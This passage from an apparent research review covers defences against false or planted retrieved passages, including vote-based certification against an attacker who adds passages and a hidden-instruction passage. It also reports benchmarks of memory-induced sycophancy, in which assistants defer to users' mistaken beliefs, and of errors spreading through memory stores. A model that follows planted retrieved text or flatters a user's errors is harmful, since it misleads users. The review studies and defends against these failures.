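IGD recovered most of the accuracy lost to false passages, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.8 points when the passages were good. Whether it is worth using depends on how often the search returns false text. Qwen3-32B gained 48.4 points with false passages and lost 2.4 with good ones, so it would break even if about 5 per cent of questions came with false passages. Llama-3-8B would break even at about 15 per cent. These estimates are rough because the good and false passages came with different questions.

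Simpler rules that choose between two finished answers reduced accuracy more than IGD did when the retrieved passages were good. One such rule compares the model's confidence in its closed-book answer with its confidence in the answer from the passages. With Qwen2.5-14B, it did nearly as well as IGD on two of the three sets with false passages. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, its accuracy was 49.2 per cent, compared with 87.8 for IGD and 94.2 for ordinary RAG.

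IGD needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It also computes five predictions for each token instead of one, and Jin and colleagues give no running times.

The method also depends on what the model already knows. On one set, Mistral-7B answered only 39.4 per cent of questions correctly without retrieved text, and IGD reached 37.0 per cent. IGD can also avoid repeating a falsehood and still fail to give the correct answer. Across the three sets with false passages, it reduced the share of answers that repeated the falsehood from 57.9 to 22.5 per cent, but nearly a fifth of its answers were refusals or other errors.

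### Letting the passages vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which relies on agreement among the retrieved passages. Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single bad one can change how the model uses the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers.

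For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply counts votes. Suppose that ten passages produce seven votes for Kubrick and three for Hitchcock, and that an attacker can rewrite one of them. The worst the attacker can do is turn a Kubrick vote into a Hitchcock vote, which leaves Kubrick ahead by 6 to 4. Each rewritten passage can reduce the lead by two, so an attacker who controls m passages cannot change the winner if

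lead > 2m

An original vote of 6 to 4 would not be safe against one bad passage, because it could become 5 to 5.

Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds a passage instead of rewriting one. The new passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten, leaving nine votes that the attacker cannot alter. It can add only one vote for the runner-up, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than one among those nine. With m added passages, the lead among the remaining 10 − m must exceed m. A lead of three among the original ten is also enough against one added passage, since losing a passage reduces the lead to two at worst.

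This guarantee holds whatever the bad passage contains, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. But it protects the winning answer even when that answer is wrong. The researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they can prove the answer will be right under every attack within the limit.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Kubrick" and "It was Stanley Kubrick" are different strings. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least

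min(0.2n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". With ten answers the threshold is two, so a lone "Hitchcock" disappears. With five or fewer it is at most one, and a single bad passage can get its keyword through.

A program certifies a question by working out which sets of keywords could remain after an attack and checking that the model answers correctly from every one. The table shows results for ten passages and one added bad passage, with 100 questions in each question set. The short-answer figures are for the keyword method.

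| Questions | Mistral-7B, no attack (%) | Mistral-7B, certified (%) | Llama-2-7B, no attack (%) | Llama-2-7B, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81 | 71 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71 | 38 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61 | 26 | 56 | 31 |

The proof covers far fewer questions when the answers are free text. But a question can fail certification even if no practical attack would change its answer, and in tests of two known attacks RobustRAG did much better than the guaranteed minimums. A passage containing hidden instructions reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on the short RealtimeQA questions to 5 per cent with ordinary RAG, but accuracy was still 72 per cent with RobustRAG.

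RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It suits questions that one passage can answer. Xiang and colleagues leave to future work the questions that need facts from several passages. Putting passages into small groups can help the model answer, but one bad passage can spoil a whole group. Certified accuracy on short RealtimeQA questions fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

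Adding more retrieved passages to an ordinary prompt is a poor defence against false ones. Su and colleagues kept one false passage in the prompt and added more unaltered passages around it, but the scores barely improved. Passages that a language model had written to lead directly to the right answer did offset the false ones. A real system can't write such passages without already knowing the answer, but the result suggests that a few clear sources help more than many loosely related ones.

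### Comparing individual claims

Long answers need a finer comparison, because one page may give a film director's birth date correctly but list the wrong films. The MIRAGE method (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences instead of whole passages.

1. It fetches 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs sentences from different passages that share most of their words. A small entailment model estimates whether one supports or contradicts the other.
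3. It looks for evidence against the highest-ranked claims.
4. It scores the claims and removes those that conflict too much with the rest.
5. If the remaining claims come from at least two websites and no more than 98 per cent of the links between them are contradictions, the main model answers from those claims. Otherwise it answers closed-book.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini alter web pages by changing facts, reversing claims, inventing details or framing true statements misleadingly. They used four sets of questions that call for long answers. A program split each answer into claims, checked them against a web search and scored the answer out of 100. The table shows the average scores when GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers.

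| Method | Half the passages altered | All passages altered |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| Entailment filter from Yoran and colleagues | 64.8 | 59.1 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

With clean passages, MIRAGE scored 87.6 and ordinary RAG 85.3. When half the passages were altered, MIRAGE was the only method that did better than no retrieval. RobustRAG did worse than ordinary RAG, but ten bad passages out of twenty is far more than its guarantee covers. GPT-5 mini, the newest model that wrote answers in this study, gained about as much from MIRAGE. Its score rose from 54.4 to 80.5 with half the passages altered, and from 37.7 to 73.7 with all of them altered.

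With all passages altered, MIRAGE's 78.0 is in effect a closed-book score, because it rejected the passages for every question in a separate check of this condition. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback prompt, which tells the model to avoid speculation, may explain why MIRAGE did better than the plain closed-book prompt.

That perfect rejection rate may not hold for real websites. The limit on contradictions is very loose, and the requirement of two websites seems to account for most of the result. Without it, the score fell from 78.0 to 57.3. MIRAGE treats passages without a web address as coming from one unknown site, and GPT-4o mini was instructed to leave addresses out of the text it altered. If the altered passages also lost the addresses stored alongside them, MIRAGE could have rejected them for that reason alone.

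MIRAGE takes fairly little compute to run. For each question, it calls the main model once and uses a small local model to make an average of 55 to 128 sentence comparisons, depending on the question set. But matching sentences by shared words can miss paraphrases, and comparing them may not reveal that a passage has left out something important.

### Copied errors

RobustRAG and MIRAGE both treat agreement as evidence, so they are vulnerable when several pages repeat the same mistake. MIRAGE gives each claim the score

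s = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

where n is the number of supporting claims in other passages. Trust is a fixed rating for the type of website, such as 0.9 for an encyclopaedia and 0.2 for a forum. Relevance is the passage's search score.

Suppose that an encyclopaedia correctly credits Kubrick, two forums credit Hitchcock, and all three pages are equally relevant. Leaving out relevance, the scores are

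Kubrick: log(1) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Hitchcock: log(2) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.79

The copied error therefore gets the higher score. Eletter and colleagues chose these weights so that one reputable source could not override broad disagreement, and they acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy. They didn't test a coordinated attack. GPT-4o mini altered the passages one at a time, so the errors often contradicted each other and were easier for MIRAGE to detect.

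RobustRAG's guarantee covers coordinated attacks, but only up to a fixed number of passages. One person who puts the same false text on five of the ten retrieved pages controls five votes, and five honest writers who copy one mistaken source have the same effect.

### Facts that have changed

Relying on the model's own knowledge can stop retrieval from correcting outdated answers. If a country elects a new president after a model's training ends, the model may still be confident in the old name. IGD then treats a true passage with the new name like a false one, because it contradicts a confident and consistent closed-book answer.

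The tests of IGD provide little evidence about this risk, because in all three sets with conflicts the passage was wrong and the older answer was right. The sets with good passages show that IGD can let retrieval fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Qwen3-32B answered 43.3 per cent of those questions correctly closed-book and 82.3 per cent with IGD. This result may not apply to outdated facts, because a model often has low confidence about a fact it never learned but may have very high confidence in an outdated one.

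Comparing passages may not solve the problem, because soon after an election most pages may still give the old name. If MIRAGE rejects the passages because they conflict, the model answers from memory and gives the old name too.

The dates of the passages can help. Park and Lee discuss a question from Natural Questions about how many countries belong to OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. One retrieved passage gave 14 members as of May 2017, and another gave 15 as of June 2018. The model answered 15, but the benchmark's reference answer was 14. Both passages could be right for their dates, and neither a vote nor the model's memory would show which one the user needed.

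Xiang and colleagues do not treat dates as reliable evidence because attackers can manipulate them. A company that controls its own archive could reasonably trust a newer document over an older one, but on the open web the same rule would let anyone override a correct page by putting a later date on a false one.

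## Does remembering the user make answers steadier?

A chat assistant's memory mostly holds what one user has said, including plans, preferences, opinions and mistakes, whereas a document index usually holds text written to inform readers. An entry that accurately records a user's mistake, such as "User believes Hitchcock directed *2001*", can still lead the assistant to a false answer when the same user later asks a neutral question about the film.

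Developers add memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves. A vegetarian, for example, can get suitable recipes without mentioning their diet again. This consistency is useful, but on factual questions memory can lead the assistant to answer different users differently and to repeat a user's mistake back to them every time.

### The MIST experiment

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests), built from 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a plausible misconception that pointed to a wrong answer. Two copies of a model then acted out a conversation of up to four turns each, one as a user who held the misconception and the other as an assistant who politely corrected it. In one conversation, the user claims that adenine pairs with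 uracil in both RNA and DNA, and the assistant replies that in DNA it pairs with thymine. The test question is then what adenine pairs with in DNA.

The model under test answered each question in five conditions:

- Zero-shot: the question alone.
- Chat history: the whole conversation, followed by the question.
- Mem0, MemOS and Zep: three commercial memory products. Each one processed the conversation and extracted short entries, and the prompt listed the retrieved entries above the question.

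Mem0 stores plain statements, MemOS adds details such as dates, and Zep links its statements in a graph. The main measure is

sycophancy = right zero-shot answers that switch to the user's wrong option ÷ all right zero-shot answers

Bensal and colleagues also report how many right answers changed to any wrong answer, which is the flip rate defined earlier. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs. In the zero-shot row, the model simply answered the same question again.

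| Condition | Science: accuracy | Science: sycophancy | Science: flip rate | Moral: accuracy | Moral: sycophancy | Moral: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 87.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 94.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Chat history | 87.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 89.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Mem0 | 85.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 55.7 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| MemOS | 86.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 62.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Zep | 85.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 78.6 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

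On the moral dilemmas, a handful of entries extracted from the conversation changed many answers, while the full conversation changed few. Mem0's entries averaged 47 tokens per dilemma and cut accuracy to 55.7 per cent, little better than guessing between two options.

The effect on science questions was much smaller. GPT-5.2 changed 2.2 per cent of its right answers even when the prompt contained nothing new, so the memory products account for only 2 to 3 percentage points of the flip rate. MemOS's increase over chat history was not significant on one of the two tests. On a set of maths questions that was easy for the model, memory made no meaningful difference.

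Four other models showed the same pattern on the moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rose from 1.6 per cent with the chat history to 40.2 per cent with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2 to 69.8 per cent. The one exception on science questions was MiniMax 2.5, which was slightly less sycophantic with MemOS than with the chat history.

The moral results need careful reading because the "right" answers are those that crowd workers had agreed on. In one dilemma, a bully demands everyone's lunch money. The right answer is to stand up to him, and the user's supposed misconception is that walking away is safer, though many parents would agree with the user. Adapting advice to a person's values is not clearly an error, so the 41 per cent is a better measure of how strongly memory can change advice than of how often it makes a model wrong. The science figures are the ones to use for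 facts.

The conversations are also synthetic. Most annotators judged 90 per cent of a sample of science conversations at least partly realistic, close to the 94 per cent for real chats. But only 38 per cent of the science conversations were rated very realistic by at least one annotator, compared with 96 per cent of the real ones. Each test question was about the point on which the user was mistaken, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. All the authors work for Writer, an AI company. They used the hosted versions of the three products in March 2026, and the vendors may have changed them since.

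### How a correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. In one conversation about the health of vegetarians, the user argued that smoking habits are similar across diets. The assistant replied that they often differ and that studies should account for this. Mem0 stored the user's argument without the reply, and the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the entry with a summary of both sides, the model kept the right answer.

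Comparing two versions of the conversations supports this explanation. The assistant agreed with the user's mistake in one and firmly disagreed in the other. With the full chat history, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 15.5 per cent when the assistant had agreed and 5.3 per cent when it had disagreed. With Zep, which stores some of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. With Mem0 it fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent, as would be expected if Mem0 stored little or nothing of what the assistant said.

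Extraction is only part of the cause, however. The researchers also varied how the prompt presented the material, with these results for the moral dilemmas:

| What the prompt contained | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|
| The conversation as ordinary chat turns | 5.7 |
| The conversation as a block of text | 12.6 |
| The conversation as a block of text, in the memory prompt | 21.4 |
| Extracted entries, in the memory prompt | 31.2 |

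The same conversation, corrections included, produced almost four times as much sycophancy in the memory prompt as in ordinary chat turns. When the changes are made in this order, extraction adds 9.8 of the 25.5 points. If the entries replace the block of text before the memory prompt is introduced, extraction adds 15.1. Extraction is therefore the largest single cause, but a product that extracted perfectly could still make a model more sycophantic through how it presents the entries.

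Sycophancy seems to depend more on which parts of the conversation the memory entries keep than on how short they are. When a model wrote summaries of various lengths to replace the entries, average sycophancy fell to 57 per cent of the memory products' level on the moral dilemmas and 45 per cent on the science questions, with no consistent trend by length.

An audit in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found similar losses in two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86 to 100 per cent of cases. Hermes also kept the old value after a change in 27 to 47 per cent of cases. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for this kind of damage, in which a summary hides a statement's source, its date or a later correction.

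### When the user backs down, or was right

Memory products pick up a correction when the user states it. In conversations where the user admitted the mistake, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was lower than in those where the user held out against the same critical assistant. It fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent with Mem0, from 31.0 to 5.8 with MemOS and from 15.7 to 6.3 with Zep. A user who accepts the correction without saying so and changes the subject may therefore leave the mistake in memory.

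Bensal and colleagues also tested users who were right, and measured the repair rate.

| Questions | Chat history (%) | Mem0 (%) | MemOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40.1 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Moral | 72.3 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

The researchers conclude that memory corrects a model's wrong answers as readily as it spoils its right ones. On science questions, though, the full chat history corrected just as many answers and spoiled fewer. The correction rates for moral dilemmas are also rough, because GPT-5.2 initially got only about ten of the 200 wrong.

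These figures allow a rough estimate of how often users must be right for their stored beliefs to raise accuracy. If p is the share of stored beliefs that are right, and a, F and R are the closed-book accuracy, flip rate and repair rate as before, accuracy rises only if

p > aF ÷ [aF + (1 − a)R]

For GPT-5.2 on science questions, users would have to be right more than 50 per cent of the time with Mem0 and more than 34 per cent with the chat history. On the moral dilemmas, the thresholds are 90 and 61 per cent. Like the earlier limit on misleading passages, the calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, but a specialist asking about their own field might well do better.

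### Keeping both sides of the conversation

Since Mem0 was the most sycophantic product on the moral dilemmas, Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to it. The simplest was a warning in the prompt that memories may contain opinions and misconceptions. Another relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would extract memories from them too. The third replaced extraction with a prose summary of what the user and assistant said, at 15 to 25 per cent of the original length. To check that the system could still recall conversations, they also used LoCoMo-MC10, a set of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

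| Version | Science: sycophancy (%) | Moral: sycophancy (%) | LoCoMo-MC10: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4 | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's messages relabelled | 2.2 | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| Summary of both sides | 1.3 | 12.8 | 75.7 |

The summary worked best, and on science questions it reduced sycophancy to the level seen when the question was just asked again. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy was still about twice as high as with the full chat history. New summaries also cannot update earlier ones, so contradictions would accumulate with long use. Bensal and colleagues do not recommend the method for real products as it stands.

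In relabelling, Mem0 attributes the assistant's corrections to the user, and may record that the user "holds conflicting views" when the user held only one. This protects the answer but misrepresents the user, which defeats much of the purpose of remembering them.

Filtering out harmful entries looks harder. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict which right answers the model would lose, using the question, the entries or both. Most did little better than chance, although they had only a few hundred training examples.

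### Models also misuse accurate memories

Better extraction would not help if models defer even to accurate memories. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersistBench* by skipping extraction. Language models generated 4 to 16 memories per case, and human annotators checked every case. The researchers then placed the memories in the tested model's instructions, as many commercial assistants do.

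PersistBench covers two kinds of memory misuse. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of the user's life improperly affects an answer about another, such as when school experiences influence a medical answer. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to a stored belief, identity or claim of expertise when the question calls for a neutral answer. The benchmark has 200 cases of each, plus 100 in which the model should use a memory, so a model can't score well by ignoring all memories. Another model graded the replies. The table shows failure rates for five of the 18 models tested.

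| Model | Leakage (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Failure to use a helpful memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Median of all 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 59 per cent. The rates are high partly because the researchers selected cases that made models fail. An automated search looked for combinations of memories and questions that made three models fail, and the researchers kept those that also made three others fail. In the two misuse categories, each model answered three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure, so as few as 20 per cent of GPT-5.2's individual replies may have been sycophantic. The rates are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but they are weak evidence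 of how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

The memories contributed to the sycophancy failures, which fell substantially when the researchers switched memory off. The failures also persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. Memory may therefore make answers more consistent across wordings, but consistent with what the user already believes.

Showing the model fewer memories reduces misuse, but it also makes the model miss helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, the strictest setting reduced average sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent and leakage from 50 per cent to zero. However, failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the assistant had practically no memory left. A separate model that picked out relevant memories reduced leakage to 31 per cent but barely affected sycophancy, probably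 because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is highly relevant to a question about it.

### Deciding what a memory is good for

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, a different group from the one behind RobustRAG, divide the problem by the role that a memory should play. Their benchmark has five tasks:

- Objective facts: the model should ignore the memory. A user's association of Australia with Sydney does not make Sydney the capital.
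- Scope: the model should apply a preference only where it belongs. A user who likes the cheapest transport may need something easier when travelling with tired parents.
- Evidence: the model should follow evidence over a preference. A user's favourite software may be worse at the task in hand.
- Updates: the model should follow the user's current preference, not an old one.
- Personal advice: the model should use the memory, for instance to choose a film.

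For the tasks on facts, scope and evidence, they count a reply as sycophantic if it follows the memory when it should not. For updates, they count replies that use outdated memories, and for personal advice, they count replies that use valid memories correctly. They tested seven systems, including plain retrieval from the earlier dialogue, with five answering models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the five models, with some of the systems.

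| What the model received | Facts | Scope | Evidence | Updates | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Full dialogue | 61.7 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.3 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 49.0 |
| A-Mem | 61.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Mem0 | 63.4 | 28.0 | 41.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| LightMem | 58.7 | 33.3 | 4.3 | 51.4 | 35.0 |

On factual questions, the full dialogue alone cost the model 12.7 points of accuracy, and the seven systems cost it between 11 and 18. The share of sycophantic answers rose from 18.7 per cent with the question only to 32.7 per cent with the full dialogue. (It starts well above zero because the wrong answers are popular mistakes that the model sometimes makes unprompted.)

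This differs from MIST, where the full history did almost no harm on science questions, probably because MIST's assistant corrected the user, whereas the dialogues in MemSyco-Bench mention the user's views in passing. MIST's results support this explanation, since the full history did more harm when the assistant agreed with the user. A complete transcript protects the answer only if it contains a correction. The full dialogue didn't hurt every model, though, and GPT-4o mini's factual accuracy rose from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent.

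Memory systems differed widely on the other tasks. When a preference conflicted with evidence, A-Mem and plain retrieval beat the full dialogue by more than 20 points, while LightMem almost always failed. With another model, Qwen3-8B, LightMem retrieved the preference without the evidence in 89 per cent of these cases. With Mem0, DeepSeek's accuracy on the scope task fell by 51 points, but its sycophancy rate rose by only 4 points, so most of the extra errors were not sycophantic.

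Models often answered wrongly even when the system had retrieved the right memory. With Qwen3-8B, 61 to 62 per cent of the errors under Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant entry. When a preference had changed, the model with Mem0 was right 53.1 per cent of the time if it received only the new preference, but 26.4 per cent if it received the old one as well. Never deleting old entries may therefore cause wrong answers even when the system retrieves the current one.

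Xiang and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek not to let preferences override facts or the needs of the task. When DeepSeek was given the full dialogue, this instruction raised accuracy by 31.6 points in cases where a preference conflicted with evidence. But it lowered accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points across the systems tested, the same trade-off that PersistBench found with stricter filtering. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, reducing average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. As with pushback in a single conversation, asking a model to reconsider helps only if it has a good reason to change its answer.

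### Keeping up with a user who changes their mind

An assistant can also go wrong by remembering what a user used to think. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) studied this with 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions on health, politics, personal values or products. People wrote 40 per cent of the series and a model generated the rest. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a session and estimated the user's current beliefs on scales from −1 to 1. In a second condition, they also received the five most relevant earlier sessions.

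The test suggests that earlier sessions help a model track changes in a user's opinions. When new evidence had changed the user's belief, retrieval raised the average tracking score by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all seven models improved. However, the models are old, and because the test concerns the user's opinions, it cannot show whether memory makes factual answers more accurate or more stable.

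Myakala and colleagues also report that retrieval hardly changed their drift score, and conclude that drift is a problem of alignment, not of access to the past. Their text puts the average gain at 0.02, but the scores they list for individual models average about 0.01. The formula itself is a bigger problem. For sessions that contain no new evidence, the printed definition is

drift score = 1 − average of [(Δm · Δu) ÷ (|Δm| × |Δu| + ε)]

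Here Δm is the change in the model's estimate, Δu is the change in the user's actual belief, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the user's belief has not changed, Δu is zero, so the fraction is zero and the score is 1 whatever the model estimated, even a complete conversion.

The reported scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so they cannot all come from sessions in which beliefs stayed the same. If annotators recorded small changes in those sessions, the formula would penalise a model for following the user and reward it for moving the opposite way. Either way, nobody can reproduce the scores from the formula as written. The models were also estimating beliefs from finished transcripts, so they could not have pushed anyone towards a new opinion, contrary to what Myakala and colleagues suggest.

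## How does one error in the store reach later answers?

An assistant that writes its own memory can read back an old mistake, repeat it in an answer and then store that answer, which can spread the mistake to more answers. This is called error propagation. The original error may be accidental or planted on purpose. To study accidental errors, researchers usually insert a plausible error themselves and follow it through the system.

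### The path of a wrong entry

Suppose a user mentions watching *2001* and two Hitchcock films over a weekend. An error could then travel as follows.

1. Writing. The extraction step stores "User watched three Hitchcock films, including *2001*".
2. Updating. A week later the user praises the ending of *2001*. The system adds this to the existing entry and leaves the director as it was.
3. Retrieval. Months later the user asks who directed *2001*. The entry mentions both the film and a director, so it ranks high.
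4. Answer. The model replies "Alfred Hitchcock".
5. New entry. The system extracts "Hitchcock directed *2001*" from the latest conversation.

The memory now has two entries that agree, and the new one answers the question more directly than the old one. The error can stop spreading at any step, because an update may restore the right fact, the search may miss the entry, or the model may answer from its training instead.

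### A wrong record looks like evidence

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured how often an error in memory reaches the answer. Their system remembers long conversations that include images. They took questions it answered correctly and had a model edit the records that held the answer, either replacing the right value with a plausible wrong one (a distortion) or removing it (an omission). They then replayed the rest of the conversation, with all its memory updates, and asked the question again.

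Any edit to a memory changes what the model writes afterwards, even if the facts stay the same, so the researchers repeated each run with a harmless edit. In most cases, this edit only reordered the record's sentences.

| Inserted error | Cases | Error still in memory at the end (%) | Altered record retrieved (%) | Wrong answers after the error (%) | Wrong answers after the harmless edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
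| Distortion | 133 | 80 | 100 | 45 | 2 |
| Omission | 130 | 65 | 85 | 28 | 3 |

Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 points, and omissions raised it by 25. In 97 per cent of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the model cited the distorted record as its evidence. A user who asked for the source would therefore have seen a record that matched the answer.

The damage depended heavily on whether anything else in memory supported the right answer. A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else did, but by only 10 points when another record or a stored image did. For omissions, the increases were 59 and 5 points. These differences are very large, though part of them may be explained by the two groups containing different questions.

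A model with only one record of a fact has nothing to check it against. If a second record disagrees, the model can often notice the conflict and resolve it correctly. Memory systems may remove this protection when they merge entries on the same subject to save space. The second record helps only if it has a separate origin, which is not true of web pages that copy one another or of the second entry in the film example. Jiang and colleagues inserted only one error at a time, and they expect errors shared by several records to be the hardest to find.

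Jiang and colleagues also examined errors that arose naturally in a smaller version of the system. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether this corrected the final answer, whereas Chen and colleagues score the stages of a memory system against separate reference answers. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of 467 failures this way. Retrieval caused 34 per cent of the traced failures, writing to memory 18 per cent and updating it 10 per cent, so most began before the model wrote its answer.

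MemDoctor is a repair method. After each answer, the model lists the facts it needed and looks for them in the retrieved records, then in lower-ranked records, and then in earlier versions of the records. If a fact is missing or wrong in all of them, the model rewrites the record from the original conversation. This raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 per cent. It corrected 94 of the 467 failures but made 44 of the 1,244 right answers wrong. Unless somebody told the model that its answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions.

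### Errors that drop out of the conversation

An error may stop appearing in replies while it remains in memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, built 144 conversations about matters such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they gave the assistant either a correct reply or a nearly identical one with a single false statement. Two small open models then each continued the conversations with a simulated user for 12 more turns. After each turn, the researchers measured four outcomes:

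- Memory: whether the memory still contained the error.
- Ordinary reply: whether the model's reply to the user stated the error or relied on it.
- Direct question: whether the model repeated the error when asked about that fact.
- Preference: how probable the model found the wrong answer compared with the right one, even if it wrote neither.

They calculated preference as

log₂ P(wrong) ÷ n_wrong − log₂ P(right) ÷ n_right

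where n is the number of tokens in each answer. A positive score means that the model favours the wrong answer, after allowing for length. The table shows how much the error raised each outcome compared with the same conversation without it.

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-7B, next turn | OLMo3-7B, next turn | Over the following turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100 points | 100 points | Fades gradually |
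| Ordinary reply | 58.4 points | 64.2 points | Fades fastest, to 4.0 and 6.7 points by the twelfth turn |
| Direct question | 94.4 points | 76.7 points | Fades more slowly, especially in Qwen |
| Preference | 2.7 bits | 1.6 bits | Fades more slowly, especially in Qwen |

The 100 points for memory follow from the study's design, because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the error had entered the memory. They kept 125 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo, so at least 83 per cent of the false replies put an error in the memory. A shift of 2.7 bits means that the error multiplied the per-token probability of the wrong answer, relative to the right one, by about 6.6.

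Ordinary replies probably recovered quickest because the conversation had moved to other subjects. A developer who monitored only those replies could conclude that the error was gone, even though a direct question would still produce it.

The false reply could affect later turns if the system stored it, or if the user believed it and based the next question on it. Xiao and colleagues tested these two routes separately, and storage had the larger effect on every outcome except ordinary replies, where the difference was less clear. Mistakes about plans were a partial exception, because they often changed what the user asked next.

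The researchers then tried to undo the error just before the third turn after it appeared. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining effect on direct questions by 27.5 per cent, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2 per cent, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3 per cent. These are best cases, because the clean versions came from a parallel conversation without the error. They still show why correcting a memory entry may not be enough while the conversation that produced it stays open, because the false reply remains in the context and can influence the next answer and the next entry.

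A second model re-judged the replies and counted fewer errors overall, but the main patterns were the same. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the ranking of the effects.

### Updating can remove errors or create them

In most of these tests, the model rewrote its whole memory after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared. When Xiao and colleagues stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory throughout. That is almost inevitable in a store that never rewrites old entries. The comparison did not show whether those errors also reached more answers.

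Frequently rewriting entries to remove mistakes can also damage correct ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Stable-RAG, tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from small coloured grids. GPT-5.4 wrote general lessons from the puzzles and revised them repeatedly, and it was given the correct solutions each time.

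The researchers used 33 puzzles that the model had solved without memory at least once in ten runs. Its average accuracy on them was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of memory updates and 38.5 per cent after ten. The solutions were correct, so the rewriting must have introduced the faults. In a related test on 19 puzzles that the model had solved, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with lessons written from all the solutions at once, but fell to 52.6 per cent with lessons updated after each puzzle.

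Zhang and colleagues describe how a model revising its stored lessons may combine lessons from puzzles that only look alike, or drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. Each revision also starts from the previous one, so an early mistake can shape everything written later.

Newer models had similar trouble when they managed their own memories over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, rose to 80 with it and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40 per cent, peaked at 58 and ended at 48, still a gain overall. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall, because some peaks are partly luck. But two of the four models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, finished below their scores without memory.

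Keeping the original records of past attempts was often about as useful as keeping lessons drawn from them. The records also allow a later process to check the lessons, but they grow without limit.

### Agents repeat their own examples

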